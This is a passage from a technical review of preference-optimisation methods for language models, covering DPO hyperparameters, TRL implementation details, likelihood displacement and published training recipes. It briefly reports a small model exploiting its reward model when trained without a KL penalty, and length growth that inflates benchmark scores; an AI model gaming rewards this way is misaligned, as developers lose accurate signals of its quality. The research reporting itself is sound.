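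An earlier search, which started from slightly different SFT models, used the held-out loss to decide which settings to try next. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model, the setting with the lowest loss had a learning rate of 4.7 × 10⁻⁵, more than ten times the highest rate in the shared grid, and it ranked 16th out of 18 on chat. But for the 4- and 14-billion-parameter models, the lowest-loss settings were the best on the static benchmarks.

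Part of the trouble is that β changes the loss even when the policy stays the same. If the gap h between the chosen and rejected responses' log-ratios is 5, the loss is 0.67 at β = 0.01 and 0.60 at β = 0.04. Comparing learning rates at a fixed β removes this effect, but the loss was still an unreliable guide to benchmark performance. Its rank correlation with the average over all benchmarks, where 1 means that lower losses always go with better scores, ranged from −0.67 for the smallest model to 0.67 for the largest.

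The underlying reason, as earlier sections explain, is that the loss measures how the policy scores existing responses, not the quality of the responses it generates. The loss also stays the same if both responses in a pair lose probability by the same factor. Guo, Li and Chen (2025) note that models trained with such losses tend to drift away from the expected output patterns.

The share of training pairs that the implicit reward orders correctly is also an unreliable measure for ranking learning rates. It ranked them almost perfectly for the two smallest models, with correlations of 0.95 and 1.00, but the correlations for the three larger models were −0.23, −0.40 and 0.11.

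### Settings that suit one goal, size or dataset

The best learning rate and β also depend on what the developer wants to improve. The table lists the best values for each goal, with learning rates in millionths.

| Model size | Best for chat | Best for static benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 8, β = 0.01 | 4, β = 0.04 |
| 1.7B | 4, β = 0.02 | 8, β = 0.01 |
| 4B | 0.4, β = 0.01 | 2, β = 0.01 |
| 8B | 0.4, β = 0.01 | 4, β = 0.01 |
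| 14B | 0.4, β = 0.01 | 4, β = 0.02 |

For the two largest models, the best learning rate for static benchmarks is ten times the best one for chat. Many of the best values, including every β of 0.01, are at the edge of the tested range, so the true optimum may be outside it.

The chat benchmarks mostly ranked the settings similarly, with average correlations between 0.47 and 0.84. The static benchmarks' rankings were barely correlated (−0.10 to 0.27), which is understandable because these benchmarks test different abilities. Replacing the judge, a Qwen model, with a Google Gemma model barely changed the overall chat rankings, except for the smallest model, where the two judges' rankings had a correlation of −0.27.

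Developers often tune a small model and reuse its settings on a larger one. This worked perfectly from 0.6 to 1.7 billion parameters, but the setting chosen at 1.7 billion was almost the worst of the nine at 4 billion, with a regret of 0.997. Settings did not always transfer better between closer sizes, since the 0.6-billion-parameter model's best setting had a regret of only 0.29 at 8 billion. Rankings of the settings can also differ between model families at similar sizes, and those for Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B had a correlation of −0.40.

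Changing the preference data had an equally large effect. The team reran the nine shared settings on UltraFeedback from the same SFT models. For the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models, the best setting on each dataset was the worst on the other. On UltraFeedback, the best learning rate was 4 × 10⁻⁶ instead of 1 × 10⁻⁶, and the best β was 0.04 instead of 0.01.

Dataset size may also have affected which settings worked best. UltraFeedback is smaller, so one pass took 469 updates instead of 2,031. The learning rate multiplied by the number of updates is almost the same for both winning settings, which suggests that the shorter run may have needed larger steps. The difference in run length does not explain the change in β.

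Choosing settings with a short trial on the target model worked better than borrowing them from another model. After 30% of training, the rankings of the settings correlated at 0.63 to 0.90 with the final rankings over all benchmarks. At 4 billion parameters, the setting that ranked first at that point also ranked first at the end. The correlation was lowest for the largest model, where a mistake matters most, so Mahadik and colleagues recommend using early results to rule out weak settings rather than to choose the best one.

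### What β means in each loss

The same β has different effects in different methods, although papers often report it as if it were one shared setting. Tang and colleagues showed that DPO, IPO and the hinge loss are functions of the same log-ratio gap, but β enters each function differently. The table compares what β = 0.1 implies for this gap under each method. The last two rows measure the gap per token.

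| Loss | What β sets | Effect of β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | scale of the implicit reward | a 73% preference gives a gap of 10 |
| Hinge | reciprocal of the required gap | the loss is zero from a gap of 10 |
| IPO, summed over tokens | target gap, 1/(2β) | a target of 5 for the whole response |
| IPO, averaged over tokens | target gap, 1/(2β) | a target of 5 per token |
| SimPO with γ = 1 | scale of the average log-probability | a 73% preference gives a gap of 20 per token |

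The effect of β in RLHF also depends on the scale of the reward model. Only the ratio r/β enters the optimal policy, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. DPO has no separate reward scale to adjust, because the labels determine how large the implicit reward differences should be.

TRL, a widely used training library from the AI company Hugging Face, makes these differences easy to overlook. Its *DPO Trainer* documents a single beta argument, with a default of 0.1, for more than a dozen losses. A developer can switch from DPO to IPO by changing one word in the configuration, but if beta stays at 0.1, the switch also changes how far training moves the policy.

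Some losses replace β with two coefficients, because a single β could not control both of their effects. *3D-Properties* (2024) writes the SLiC loss with one coefficient for the required gap between the responses and another for the weight of a term that imitates the chosen response. Raising the first makes training separate the responses further, and raising the second helps keep the chosen response likely.

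β also interacts with the learning rate. At the start of DPO training, β only multiplies the whole gradient by a constant, which common optimisers largely cancel, so it matters little at first. It begins to matter as the gaps grow, because it determines how large a gap must be before the push on that pair fades. A run with a low learning rate may never reach that point. For this reason, a search that fixes one setting while varying the other can miss the best combination.

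### Why SimPO's two settings are hard to choose

SimPO adds the margin γ to the settings that a developer must choose. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ξ-DPO*, examined why β and γ are difficult to tune. Let Δ be the difference between the average log-probabilities per token of the chosen and rejected responses. Leaving γ aside, the strength of SimPO's push on a pair is β σ(−βΔ), which gives these values:

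| β | Chosen behind by 0.5 | Equal | Chosen ahead by 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.46 | 1.00 | 0.54 |
| 5 | 4.62 | 2.50 | 0.38 |
| 10 | 9.93 | 5.00 | 0.07 |

Raising β strengthens the push on misordered pairs but weakens it on pairs that the policy already separates well. A pair that is wrong by 0.5 gets 2.7 times the push of a pair that is right by 0.5 at β = 2, and about 150 times at β = 10. A large β therefore effectively removes well-separated pairs from training, and a developer cannot adjust the push on one kind of pair without changing it on the other.

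Fan and colleagues use this to explain earlier experiments with DPO. When the chosen and rejected responses were close in quality, raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 lowered the win rate from 43% to 33%. When they differed widely in quality, the same change raised it from 7% to 31%. The best β therefore depends on how many pairs of each kind a dataset contains, which developers rarely know in advance.

The margin γ moves the point where the push falls to half its maximum to Δ = γ/β, so the same γ requires a different separation at each β. Fan and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model with three margins and had GPT-4 judge the results.

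| Data | β | γ = 6 | γ = 3 | γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small quality gaps | 2 | 3.2% | 46.9% | 49.5% |
| Large quality gaps | 10 | 31.5% | 30.7% | 30.2% |

They conclude that the effect of γ depends on the quality gaps in the data, but β also differs between the rows. At β = 2, a margin of 6 puts the halfway point at a difference of 3 per token, so the tokens of the chosen response must be about 20 times as probable on average. At β = 10, the halfway point is only 0.6. The collapse to 3.2% may therefore come from the ratio γ/β rather than from the data, and the experiment cannot separate the two.

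Their alternative, ξ-DPO, replaces the difference with a ratio. If a_w and a_l are the average log-probabilities per token, the ratio is

(a_w − a_l) / |a_w + a_l|

Multiplying both averages by β leaves the ratio unchanged, so β cancels. The ratio always lies between −1 and 1. The loss penalises the squared distance below a target, ξ, and penalises ratios above ξ only weakly. For the earlier example pair, with averages of −0.8 and −1.2, the ratio is 0.2.

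A developer sets ξ by computing the ratio for every pair before training and choosing a percentile of those ratios. Fan and colleagues suggest a value between the 90th and 95th percentiles when a strong reward model built the dataset and the gaps are small, and between the 97th and 99.9th when a weaker one built it and the gaps are large. They report that results are stable within a reasonable range and better than those of existing methods. The developer has to decide which kind of dataset it is, but ξ is the only number to tune besides the learning rate.

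If both averages in the example fall by 1, their difference stays at 0.4 but the ratio drops from 0.2 to 0.1. ξ-DPO's loss therefore rises, while SimPO's does not change. This may help explain why the average log-probability of the chosen responses rose during ξ-DPO training but fell under AlphaDPO, a variant of SimPO. Any advantage of ξ-DPO may then come partly from its different loss, not only from easier tuning.

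### Changes to the method under the same name

Two implementations of a loss can differ even with the same learning rate and β. One of the most consequential choices is whether to sum or average the log-probabilities of a response's tokens. DPO's derivation requires the sum, which is the log-probability of the whole response. TRL also offers a version that divides the sum by the number of tokens, and some developers use this length-normalised DPO in production.

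If all responses had 100 tokens, averaging the log-ratios over tokens would have the same effect as dividing β by 100. But responses differ in length, so averaging can also change which response has the higher log-ratio. Suppose the chosen response has 200 tokens and a summed log-ratio of 2, and the rejected one has 50 tokens and a summed log-ratio of 1. The chosen response's log-ratio is higher by 1 when summed, but lower by 0.01 when averaged.

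Another choice is whether the reference model stays fixed. TRL has an option, off by default, that periodically replaces it with a blend of 60% current policy and 40% old reference. This shrinks the log-ratios, so training again pushes strongly on pairs it had already separated. In the extreme case where the policy replaces the reference completely, IPO's target at β = 0.1 would be another gap of 5 after each replacement, and the policy could move much further from the SFT model than β suggests. At the default interval of 512 updates, the runs on Dolci-Instruct-DPO would have had three replacements and the shorter runs on UltraFeedback none.

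Label smoothing, which allows for wrong labels, also changes the loss's target. With smoothing and β both set to 0.1, conservative DPO stops widening the gap at about 22. In TRL, the smoothing setting is the probability of a flipped label for robust DPO, typically 0.1, but a small constant of about 0.001 for EXO, another loss.

Developers may also add an imitation term on the chosen response, as ORPO does. Its strength depends on the same choice between sums and averages. For the example pair, DPO at β = 0.1 multiplies the gradient of the chosen response's log-probability by 0.038. An imitation term with a weight of 1 adds 1 to that multiplier if it sums over the response's 100 tokens and 0.01 if it averages over them. Summing therefore makes training mostly imitation, while averaging leaves DPO with the larger effect.

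The name SLiC covers several variants. The version in *3D-Properties* always trains the model to imitate the chosen response, unlike Zhao and colleagues' original. The hinge loss in Tang and colleagues' family of losses has no imitation term.

Limiting the length of training text can remove information. By default, TRL keeps only the first 1,024 tokens of a prompt and response combined. If two long answers to a maths problem differ only in their final steps, truncation may leave two identical texts with opposite labels.

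### The IPO loss in TRL

A correction to the TRL library shows how an implementation detail can affect a comparison of methods. The library's developers announced support for IPO in the release notes *IPO & KTO & cDPO loss, DPOTrainer enhancements, automatic tags for xxxTrainer*. In a later release, *DPO important fixes*, they reported fixing problems with the IPO loss, "leading to consistent results" in their newest experiments. Readers of *RLHF and alternatives*, a series by the data-labelling software company Argilla, had to install the development version of TRL to try IPO because of a "discrepancy".

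The release notes do not describe the error. By the usual account, TRL had summed the token log-probabilities instead of averaging them, as IPO's inventors intended, and Hugging Face then had to rerun and correct a published comparison of DPO, IPO and KTO.

The mistake is easy to make because Azar and colleagues' formula contains the probability of the whole response, which corresponds to a sum. At β = 0.1, the target gap between two 100-token responses is 5 in the summed version and 500 in the averaged version. A developer would have to raise β from 0.1 to 10 to give the averaged version the same target as the summed one. Anyone who compared IPO with DPO before the fix was testing a different loss from the one IPO's inventors intended, and careful work with the data would not have revealed this.

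### What a fair comparison must tune and report

A fair comparison between losses requires a separate search for each one, over the learning rate and that loss's own coefficients together. Using the same β for every loss is not enough, and neither is using the values from the older method's original paper, which may suit another model or dataset. In the experiments on Qwen3, a borrowed setting could reduce performance by more than DPO's entire gain over the SFT model, so a new loss could appear better only because its inventors tuned it and not the baseline.

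The searches should also have similar budgets. Trying four values of each setting takes 16 runs for DPO, which has two settings, and 64 for SimPO, which has three. If both methods get 16 runs, SimPO's search is coarser, but if SimPO gets 64, it has more chances to score well by luck. A plot of the best score against the number of runs would show both effects. If the best value of a setting is at the edge of the range, the search has to continue past that edge.

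Researchers should choose settings by response quality and then report results on different prompts, because the best of many runs on one benchmark is partly due to luck. Repeating the runs for the best few settings with several random seeds would show how much of a lead is noise. Comparing policies at equal KL divergence, as Tang and colleagues did for online and offline training, would also help.

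A published comparison should state the hyperparameter ranges searched, the number of updates, the starting checkpoint and the judge. It should also give the exact loss as the code computes it, including how it handles length, any reference-model updates, smoothing or added terms, the truncation limit and the library version.

Meeting this standard takes a lot of computing. Mahadik and colleagues used 11,849 NVIDIA H100 GPU-hours to study one loss, with a single seed per setting. Short trial runs can reduce the computing needed. Search methods that learn from earlier trials may also help, but in simulations based on the team's finished runs, they beat random search only when there was enough computing for several full rounds of training.

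## Measurements of how much of the order trained models learn

To see how training affected a policy's handling of the preference data, researchers compute the probabilities that the trained policy gives to both responses in each pair. Benchmark scores don't measure this, because they rate only the model's new responses. Researchers have found that the policy often still gives the rejected response the higher probability, and that training often makes both responses less likely.

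### Two kinds of accuracy

Ranking accuracy is the share of pairs in which the policy gives the chosen response the higher probability. Reward accuracy is the share in which the chosen response has the higher implicit reward, which compares the policy with the reference model. DPO's loss depends only on implicit rewards, so it can fall while ranking accuracy stays the same. The table shows this for the earlier example pair, with β = 0.1.

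| Model | Chosen, log-probability | Rejected, log-probability | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | −82 | −57 | 0.69 |
| Policy during training | −80 | −60 | 0.47 |
| Policy when the two are equal | −70 | −70 | 0.08 |

The policy in the second row ranks the pair correctly by reward accuracy but not by ranking accuracy. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) proves that if the reference model favours the rejected response by c in log-probability, the policy ranks the pair correctly only when the loss is at most −log σ(βc). Here c is 25, so the loss has to fall to 0.08. At that loss, the weight DPO's gradient gives the pair is less than a sixth of its initial value.

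Even perfect training may not reverse the ranking. If 73% of judges prefer the chosen response, the best policy closes only 10 points of the 25-point gap. More than 92% would have to prefer it for the best policy to rank it first.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) derive the same condition on the reference model in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, and conclude that DPO and RLHF pursue different objectives when the condition fails. But the equivalence result covered earlier does not depend on this condition. When it fails, the optimum that both methods share ranks the pair wrongly, because keeping the policy close to the reference model preserves that model's mistake.

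### Accuracies of models from 2023 and 2024

Chen and colleagues measured four public chat models, some trained with DPO and others with RLHF. Ranking accuracy was below 60% on most common preference datasets. The table shows results on AlpacaFarm, a dataset for which they could also calculate the accuracy of a perfectly trained policy. That accuracy depends on β, so the table gives its median over a range of β values.

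| Model | Accuracy | Ideal | Accuracy per token | Ideal per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B DPO | 42% | 99% | 54% | 98% |
| Tulu 2 7B DPO | 42% | 99% | 53% | 97% |
| Gemma 7B IT | 40% | 93% | 54% | 73% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 40% | 99% | 53% | 97% |

The accuracies in the first column are below the 50% expected by chance, probably because chosen responses tend to be longer, which lowers their total probability. Averaging the log-probabilities over tokens brings accuracy just above 50%. Chen and colleagues caution that the averaged measure may mean little in practice, because it is unclear how to generate text from length-normalised probabilities.

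The gaps of 19 to 59 points between the real models and the ideal policy probably overstate how badly training worked. The ideal policy learns from judgements of these same pairs, whereas developers trained the real models on other data. The calculation also treats unanimous judgements as almost certain, which lets the ideal policy reverse nearly any ranking by the reference model.

Better evidence comes from models the team itself trained on HH-RLHF and tested on a sample of the training pairs. When a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model reached its lowest validation loss, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs the reference model ranked wrongly. The loss had fallen mostly because the margins grew on pairs that were already ranked correctly. The hardest pairs to correct had much longer responses than the easy ones.

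All these models date from early 2024 or earlier, so the percentages may not describe current models. The 2026 experiments on Qwen3 in the previous section tracked reward accuracy, so their results do not update these percentages.

### When the chosen response becomes less likely

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call it likelihood displacement when the average log-probability of the chosen responses falls while the loss decreases. A pairwise loss permits this. In the training curves of *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025), the chosen response's log-probability rises slowly and then declines, while the rejected response's falls throughout. *ACPO* (2026) reports a similar rise and fall for a model that handles both images and text.

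Some decline in the likelihood of the chosen responses is expected. Developers often fine-tune the reference model on the chosen responses before DPO, so the responses resemble its samples. The average of log(π/π_ref) over the reference model's samples is −KL(π_ref ‖ π), which starts at zero and becomes negative as soon as the policy changes. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that win rates rose at first as the chosen responses became less likely, and fell only after their likelihood had dropped further.

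Razin and colleagues call displacement benign when the probability that the preferred response loses goes to equally good responses, and catastrophic when it goes to much worse ones. They produced both kinds by training models with DPO on one prompt at a time, with one-token answers. When they trained Llama 3 8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but much of it went to other spellings such as "yes". When they trained OLMo 1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. These figures are averages over ten prompts, each measured at the point of the largest fall.

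### How probability reaches the opposite answer

The effect comes from how a language model scores the next token. The model turns the text so far into a list of numbers, called a hidden embedding, and has another list for each token. To get a token's score, it multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the products. A DPO step moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the chosen token's list minus the rejected token's list. The tokens whose scores rise most are those whose lists point in that direction, and the chosen token may not be one of them.

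Suppose the lists are (−2, 1) for "No", (−3, −1) for "Never" and (2, 1) for "Yes". Subtracting the list for "Never" from the list for "No" gives (1, 2). A step in this direction leaves the score of "No" unchanged, lowers the score of "Never" and raises the score of "Yes". The score of "Yes" rises because "Never" is the stronger negative, so moving away from it means moving towards "Yes".

| Token | Change in score for a full step | Probability before | After half a step |
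|---|---|---|---|
| No | 0 | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| Never | −5 | 0.05 | 0.002 |
| Yes | +4 | 0.15 | 0.58 |

The DPO loss has improved because "No" is now about 195 times as likely as "Never", up from 16 times. But the most likely answer is now "Yes".

In longer responses, displacement also depends on how similar the hidden embeddings of the two responses are. Razin and colleagues measure this with the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. If H_w and H_l are the sums of the hidden embeddings over the tokens of the chosen and rejected responses, the score is

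CHES = H_w · H_l − H_w · H_w

They sorted UltraFeedback's pairs by this score and trained models on groups of 512 pairs from different parts of the list. The chosen responses' log-probability fell more in groups with higher scores and rose in the lowest-scoring groups. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict displacement.

According to *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), a DPO step raises a response's probability if the response wins more often than the policy's implicit rewards predict. A response chosen in one pair can therefore become less likely if it loses in most others.

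### Refusals that turned into harmful answers

Razin and colleagues then tried to train two chat models to refuse more of the unsafe requests in the safety benchmark SORRY-Bench. Each model wrote two responses per request. They ranked refusals above answers that complied, and used a reward model to rank the responses when both refused or both complied. DPO on these pairs instead lowered the refusal rate on the training prompts, from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama 3 8B Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma 2B, with similar drops on held-out prompts.

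In over 70% of the pairs, both responses were refusals. These pairs were ties for the purpose of the training, but the reward model ranked them anyway. Ranking them at random gave similar results. Such pairs never compare a refusal with a harmful answer, so training on them did not counteract the shift of probability from refusals to harmful answers.

### Remedies for displacement

Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores prevented the drop and raised the refusal rates. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but keeping more lowered the rates again. The filter tended to discard pairs whose two responses were of the same kind and keep pairs with one refusal and one harmful answer. Adding an imitation term on the chosen response also prevented the drop, but it raised refusals less than filtering did. But filtering discards most of the data, and developers may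 not need it for general instruction following, where Razin and colleagues think displacement is often benign.

Pal and colleagues proposed DPO-Positive (DPOP) in 2024. It adds a penalty only when the chosen response becomes less likely than under the reference model. Keeping chosen responses likely does not guarantee that the policy learns the order. Gopalan and colleagues tested DPOP on their three-response example, using 50 comparisons of the first and third responses and five of each of the other two pairs. DPOP and IPO failed in the same way as DPO, while AuxDPO kept the correct order.

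Chen, Chen and colleagues (*ComPO*, 2025) try to use pairs of similar responses instead of discarding them. They set aside pairs whose two responses differ in log-probability by at most 3 under the reference model, run DPO on the rest, and then return to 100 of the pairs they set aside. For these, they test well over a thousand small random changes to the model's output layer, checking whether each one raises the chosen response's probability and lowers the rejected one's, and combine the results into an update.

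For Llama 3 8B Instruct, the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 32.6% with ordinary DPO, 32.9% when the similar pairs were left out, and 35.8% after ComPO. The ComPO figure is the best of five runs, but the other figures are not. The effect on displacement was tiny. In the best trial reported for this model, the chosen response became about 3% more likely. Results for Mistral 7B were mixed.

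Other proposals change the loss. *ACPO* acts mainly on the rejected response and keeps the chosen response's implicit reward fairly steady. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) looks for alternatives to the KL penalty that stop the probabilities of both responses from falling towards zero.

### Over-optimisation

In RLHF, training against a reward model eventually makes responses worse, because the policy learns to produce responses that the reward model scores too highly. Rafailov and colleagues showed that methods without a separate reward model also deteriorate. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and SLiC's hinge loss, each with seven values of β. They used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

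Win rates rose with KL divergence at first and then fell. With a weak pull towards the reference model, most 6.9-billion-parameter runs performed best after a quarter of the data. The smallest models deteriorated almost at once. The largest model showed little or no deterioration with IPO, which also kept it closer to the reference model at the same β. Since β has a different meaning in each loss, part of IPO's advantage may come from differences in the scale of β.

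With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the win rates roughly followed

win rate ≈ d (a − b log d)

where a and b are fitted constants. Earlier research had found the same formula for RLHF. It peaks where log d = a/b − 1. A quadratic curve in d fitted about equally well, so the data support a rise and fall more than this particular formula.

The likely cause is that these losses let probability move to responses outside the dataset. When Rafailov and colleagues trained a small network on a single preference between two short sequences of actions, DPO, IPO and the hinge loss all moved substantial probability to sequences not in the data. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proposes multiplying the loss by an importance ratio that accounts for the reference model's distribution.

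### Growth in length

Increasing length is the easiest form of over-optimisation to observe. Park and colleagues found in 2024 that responses kept getting longer throughout DPO training, even after win rates stopped improving. Rafailov and colleagues found that a response's length alone predicted its implicit reward best for the smallest model and when training kept the policy close to the reference model. They suggest that a model relies on simple features when it has little capacity or is kept close to the reference model.

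Penalising length improved length-corrected win rates, but quality still fell at high KL divergence, and at low divergence the penalised model did worse than ordinary DPO.

Later results also show how the benchmark can reward length. In the ComPO experiments on Mistral 7B Instruct, the average response length was 468, versus 513 for DPO. The length-corrected score on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 24.1% to 26.2%, but the score on Arena-Hard fell from 14.4% to 10.5%. The researchers suspect the Arena-Hard score fell because that benchmark does not correct for length.

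### Whether good responses require the order

During DPO training of a Pythia model, Chen, Malladi and colleagues found that ranking accuracy and win rate rose together while the policy was close to the reference model. As the policy moved further away, accuracy kept rising but win rate fell. The two measures agreed best when the reference model's term in the loss was strong. Rafailov and colleagues found no clear relationship between reward accuracy and win rate among models of the same size. These results are consistent with the earlier finding that online policies wrote better responses while ordering the dataset's pairs less accurately.

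In *FocalPO*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) reasoned that if DPO rarely corrects misordered pairs, training should put less weight on them. They multiply DPO's loss by p^0.05, where p is the probability that the implicit rewards assign to the recorded label. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, this raised the length-corrected score on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 48.2% to 54.7% and the Arena-Hard score from 33.1% to 34.6%. Emphasising the misordered pairs instead gave worse results than DPO. This may be due to the size of the change rather than its direction, because FocalPO reduces the gradient from a pair with p = 0.1 by about a fifth, while the opposite version reduces the gradient from a pair with p = 0.9 by about four fifths.

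Comparing published models cannot settle the question, because they differ in starting checkpoint, data, loss and settings. Measuring the same pairs before and after one training run shows how that run changed the model's ranking of them, but not whether it improved the responses the model writes.

The order of a pair may also have no practical effect. The policy in the first table gives its two responses probabilities of about e⁻⁸⁰ and e⁻⁶⁰, so it will practically never write either. Their order matters only if it reflects how the policy treats similar responses. To write well, a policy has to favour good responses over the bad ones it might produce. In the refusal experiments, that meant favouring refusals over harmful answers, but most of the training pairs did not contain that comparison.

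## What developers' published training recipes do

Most developers who publish their training recipes still use preference pairs, usually with DPO or a close variant. Lambert's *Direct Alignment Algorithms* lists Llama 3, Tülu 2 and 3, and NVIDIA's Nemotron 4 340B among the models trained with such methods. Since 2024, language models have largely replaced people as the source of the pairs. Many developers have also added reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks whether each response is correct.

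Meta's Llama 3 (2024) still relied on human annotators, who could edit the response they preferred. An edit produced a three-level order, edited ≻ chosen ≻ rejected, which contains three pairs. A ranking loss could use the whole order at once, but Lambert notes that the Plackett–Luce version of DPO is far less common in practice than the pairwise version.

For Tülu 3, also from 2024, the Allen Institute for AI used a language model to compare responses. The developers tried several losses, chose length-normalised DPO and followed it with RLVR. According to Lambert, datasets from this period showed that some responses should come from the model being trained.

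### Pairs from a large and a small model

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a recipe whose data, code and intermediate checkpoints are all public. The Allen Institute trained two kinds of model: Think, which writes out long reasoning before it answers, and Instruct, which answers directly. Both go through SFT, DPO and then reinforcement learning.

The preference data belong to a collection called Dolci. For Think, Qwen3 32B wrote every chosen response and Qwen3 0.6B every rejected one, as in the delta learning experiments, and no judge compared them. The team filtered only the chosen responses, because a wrong answer can still be useful as the rejected one. The team also used this method because few open reasoning models were available to build a varied pool for a judge.

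Lambert reports that the developers of SmolLM3, a small model from Hugging Face, independently chose the same two Qwen models. They trained on the pairs with anchored preference optimization (APO), the family that includes the pointwise APO-Zero loss, and did not add reinforcement learning.

The Instruct data combine pairs of this kind with pairs labelled by GPT-4.1, which scored responses from a pool of about 20 models. In another 10,000 pairs, the two conversations run for several turns and differ only in the last reply.

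### Evidence for a wide gap in quality

Ettinger and colleagues updated the pipeline behind their previous model, OLMo 2, with a stronger judge and newer models to write the responses. At first, the judged pairs gave no better results than the old data. They suspect that nearly all the new responses were good, which left too little contrast within each pair. They then made sure that weak models contributed to every set of responses and always used the worst response as the rejected one. The table shows scores for a 7-billion-parameter Instruct model.

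| Preference data | BigBench-Hard | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Average of nine benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT checkpoint) | 47.7 | 23.8 | 51.9 |
| OLMo 2 data | 55.6 | 35.2 | 55.5 |
| Judged pairs, newer models | 51.2 | 47.5 | 55.4 |
| Judged pairs, weak models added | 50.4 | 44.4 | 56.3 |
| Judged pairs, weak models added and worst response rejected | 53.6 | 47.0 | 57.4 |
| Size-based pairs | 49.5 | 46.1 | 57.6 |
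| Size-based and judged pairs | 66.9 | 49.8 | 60.4 |

Ettinger and colleagues conclude that the two sources of pairs complement each other. Combining them gives a 2.8-point gain over size-based pairs alone, but more than two thirds of that gain comes from BigBench-Hard, a set of reasoning tasks. The average gain on the other eight benchmarks is 1.0 point.

For Think, the team also tested whether the rejected responses were necessary. Further SFT on the chosen responses lowered a 7-billion-parameter checkpoint's average from 70.3 to 64.5, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 72.9. The team attributes the drop to the chosen responses being weaker than the examples the checkpoint had already been trained to imitate. But Qwen3 32B, the model being copied, averaged 83.2 on these benchmarks, so the checkpoint had not simply overtaken it. DPO also lowered the checkpoint's score on IFEval, a test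 of following precise instructions, from 79.7 to 75.2.

### Loss and settings

Olmo 3 uses Tülu 3's length-normalised loss with β = 5. This loss averages over tokens, so its β is on a different scale from the values in earlier sections. If both responses have 500 tokens, β = 5 has the same effect as β = 0.01 in ordinary DPO. For two reasoning traces of 10,000 tokens, the equivalent is 0.0005.

The team kept β fixed and searched over the learning rate and the number of pairs. Each model made one pass over its data.

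| Model | Pairs | Learning rate, millionths |
|---|---|---|
| Instruct 7B | 260,000 | 1 |
| Think 7B | 150,000 | 0.08 |
| Think 32B | 200,000 | 0.07 |

Mahadik and colleagues trained on the same Instruct pairs. The best learning rate for their 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model was 4 × 10⁻⁷ for chat and 2 × 10⁻⁶ for static benchmarks, and Olmo 3's value lies between the two. The best β in their experiments changed with the dataset, which suggests that keeping β fixed is risky.

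The results of the search over dataset size agree with the experiments on over-optimisation. Scores on AlpacaEval and a set of logic puzzles stopped improving after about 75,000 to 100,000 pairs, while scores on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, had not levelled off when the others began to fall. Adding pairs on a topic did not reliably improve scores on that topic, and code scores fell with more code prompts.

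Even with averaging over tokens, a policy can learn that longer responses tend to win. In a fifth of the size-based pairs, the chosen response was at least 564 tokens longer than the rejected one. Ettinger and colleagues therefore dropped chat and multi-turn pairs whose responses differed in length by more than 100 tokens. The resulting model wrote shorter answers and scored lower on maths, but the team almost always preferred it in informal tests. It also had the better benchmark results after reinforcement learning, and the team suggests this is because shorter answers made better use of that stage's 8,000-token limit.

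### Reinforcement learning after preference training

Olmo 3's last training stage uses a modified GRPO on maths, code, instruction following and chat. It skips any group of responses that all receive the same reward, since the advantages in a group of ties are all zero. The team also removed the KL penalty and saw no over-optimisation as a result. In Çağatan and Akgün's experiments, however, a small model trained without a KL penalty exploited its reward model. A program that checks answers is probably harder to exploit than a learned reward model, though Olmo 3 also uses a language model's scores for chat.

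The next table follows the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3.1 models through the three stages.

| Model and benchmark | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think, AIME 2025 | 66.2 | 70.7 | 78.1 |
| Think, IFEval | 83.9 | 80.6 | 93.8 |
| Think, AlpacaEval 2.0 | 69.1 | 78.6 | 69.1 |
| Instruct, AIME 2025 | 8.2 | 23.3 | 57.9 |
| Instruct, IFEval | 87.7 | 87.3 | 88.8 |
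| Instruct, AlpacaEval 2.0 | 42.2 | 69.7 | 59.8 |

Reinforcement learning improved scores on tasks whose answers a program can check, but it undid some of DPO's gains in chat. Think ended with the same AlpacaEval score it had before preference training. The 7-billion-parameter Think model's score, however, rose slightly during reinforcement learning, from 50.6 to 52.1.

Training on preference pairs with DPO still helped when reinforcement learning followed. Over ten benchmarks, the 7-billion-parameter Think model averaged 70.1 after SFT, 72.7 after DPO, 71.9 after reinforcement learning without DPO, and 74.1 after both. The team evaluated each version only once, so small differences may be noise. DPO also avoids generating responses during training, which took about five times as much computing as updating the model in the 32-billion-parameter reinforcement learning run.

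### Preference training after reinforcement learning

Mistral AI puts the preference stage last in training the models described in *Ministral 3* (2026), which have 3, 8 and 14 billion parameters. The reasoning versions go through SFT, GRPO and then online DPO, while the instruct versions go straight from SFT to online DPO.

For each prompt, the policy writes two responses, and a pairwise reward model estimates the probability p that the first is better. The loss counts both possible labels, weighted by their probabilities. Apart from a rescaling of β, this amounts to

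−p log σ(m) − (1 − p) log σ(−m)

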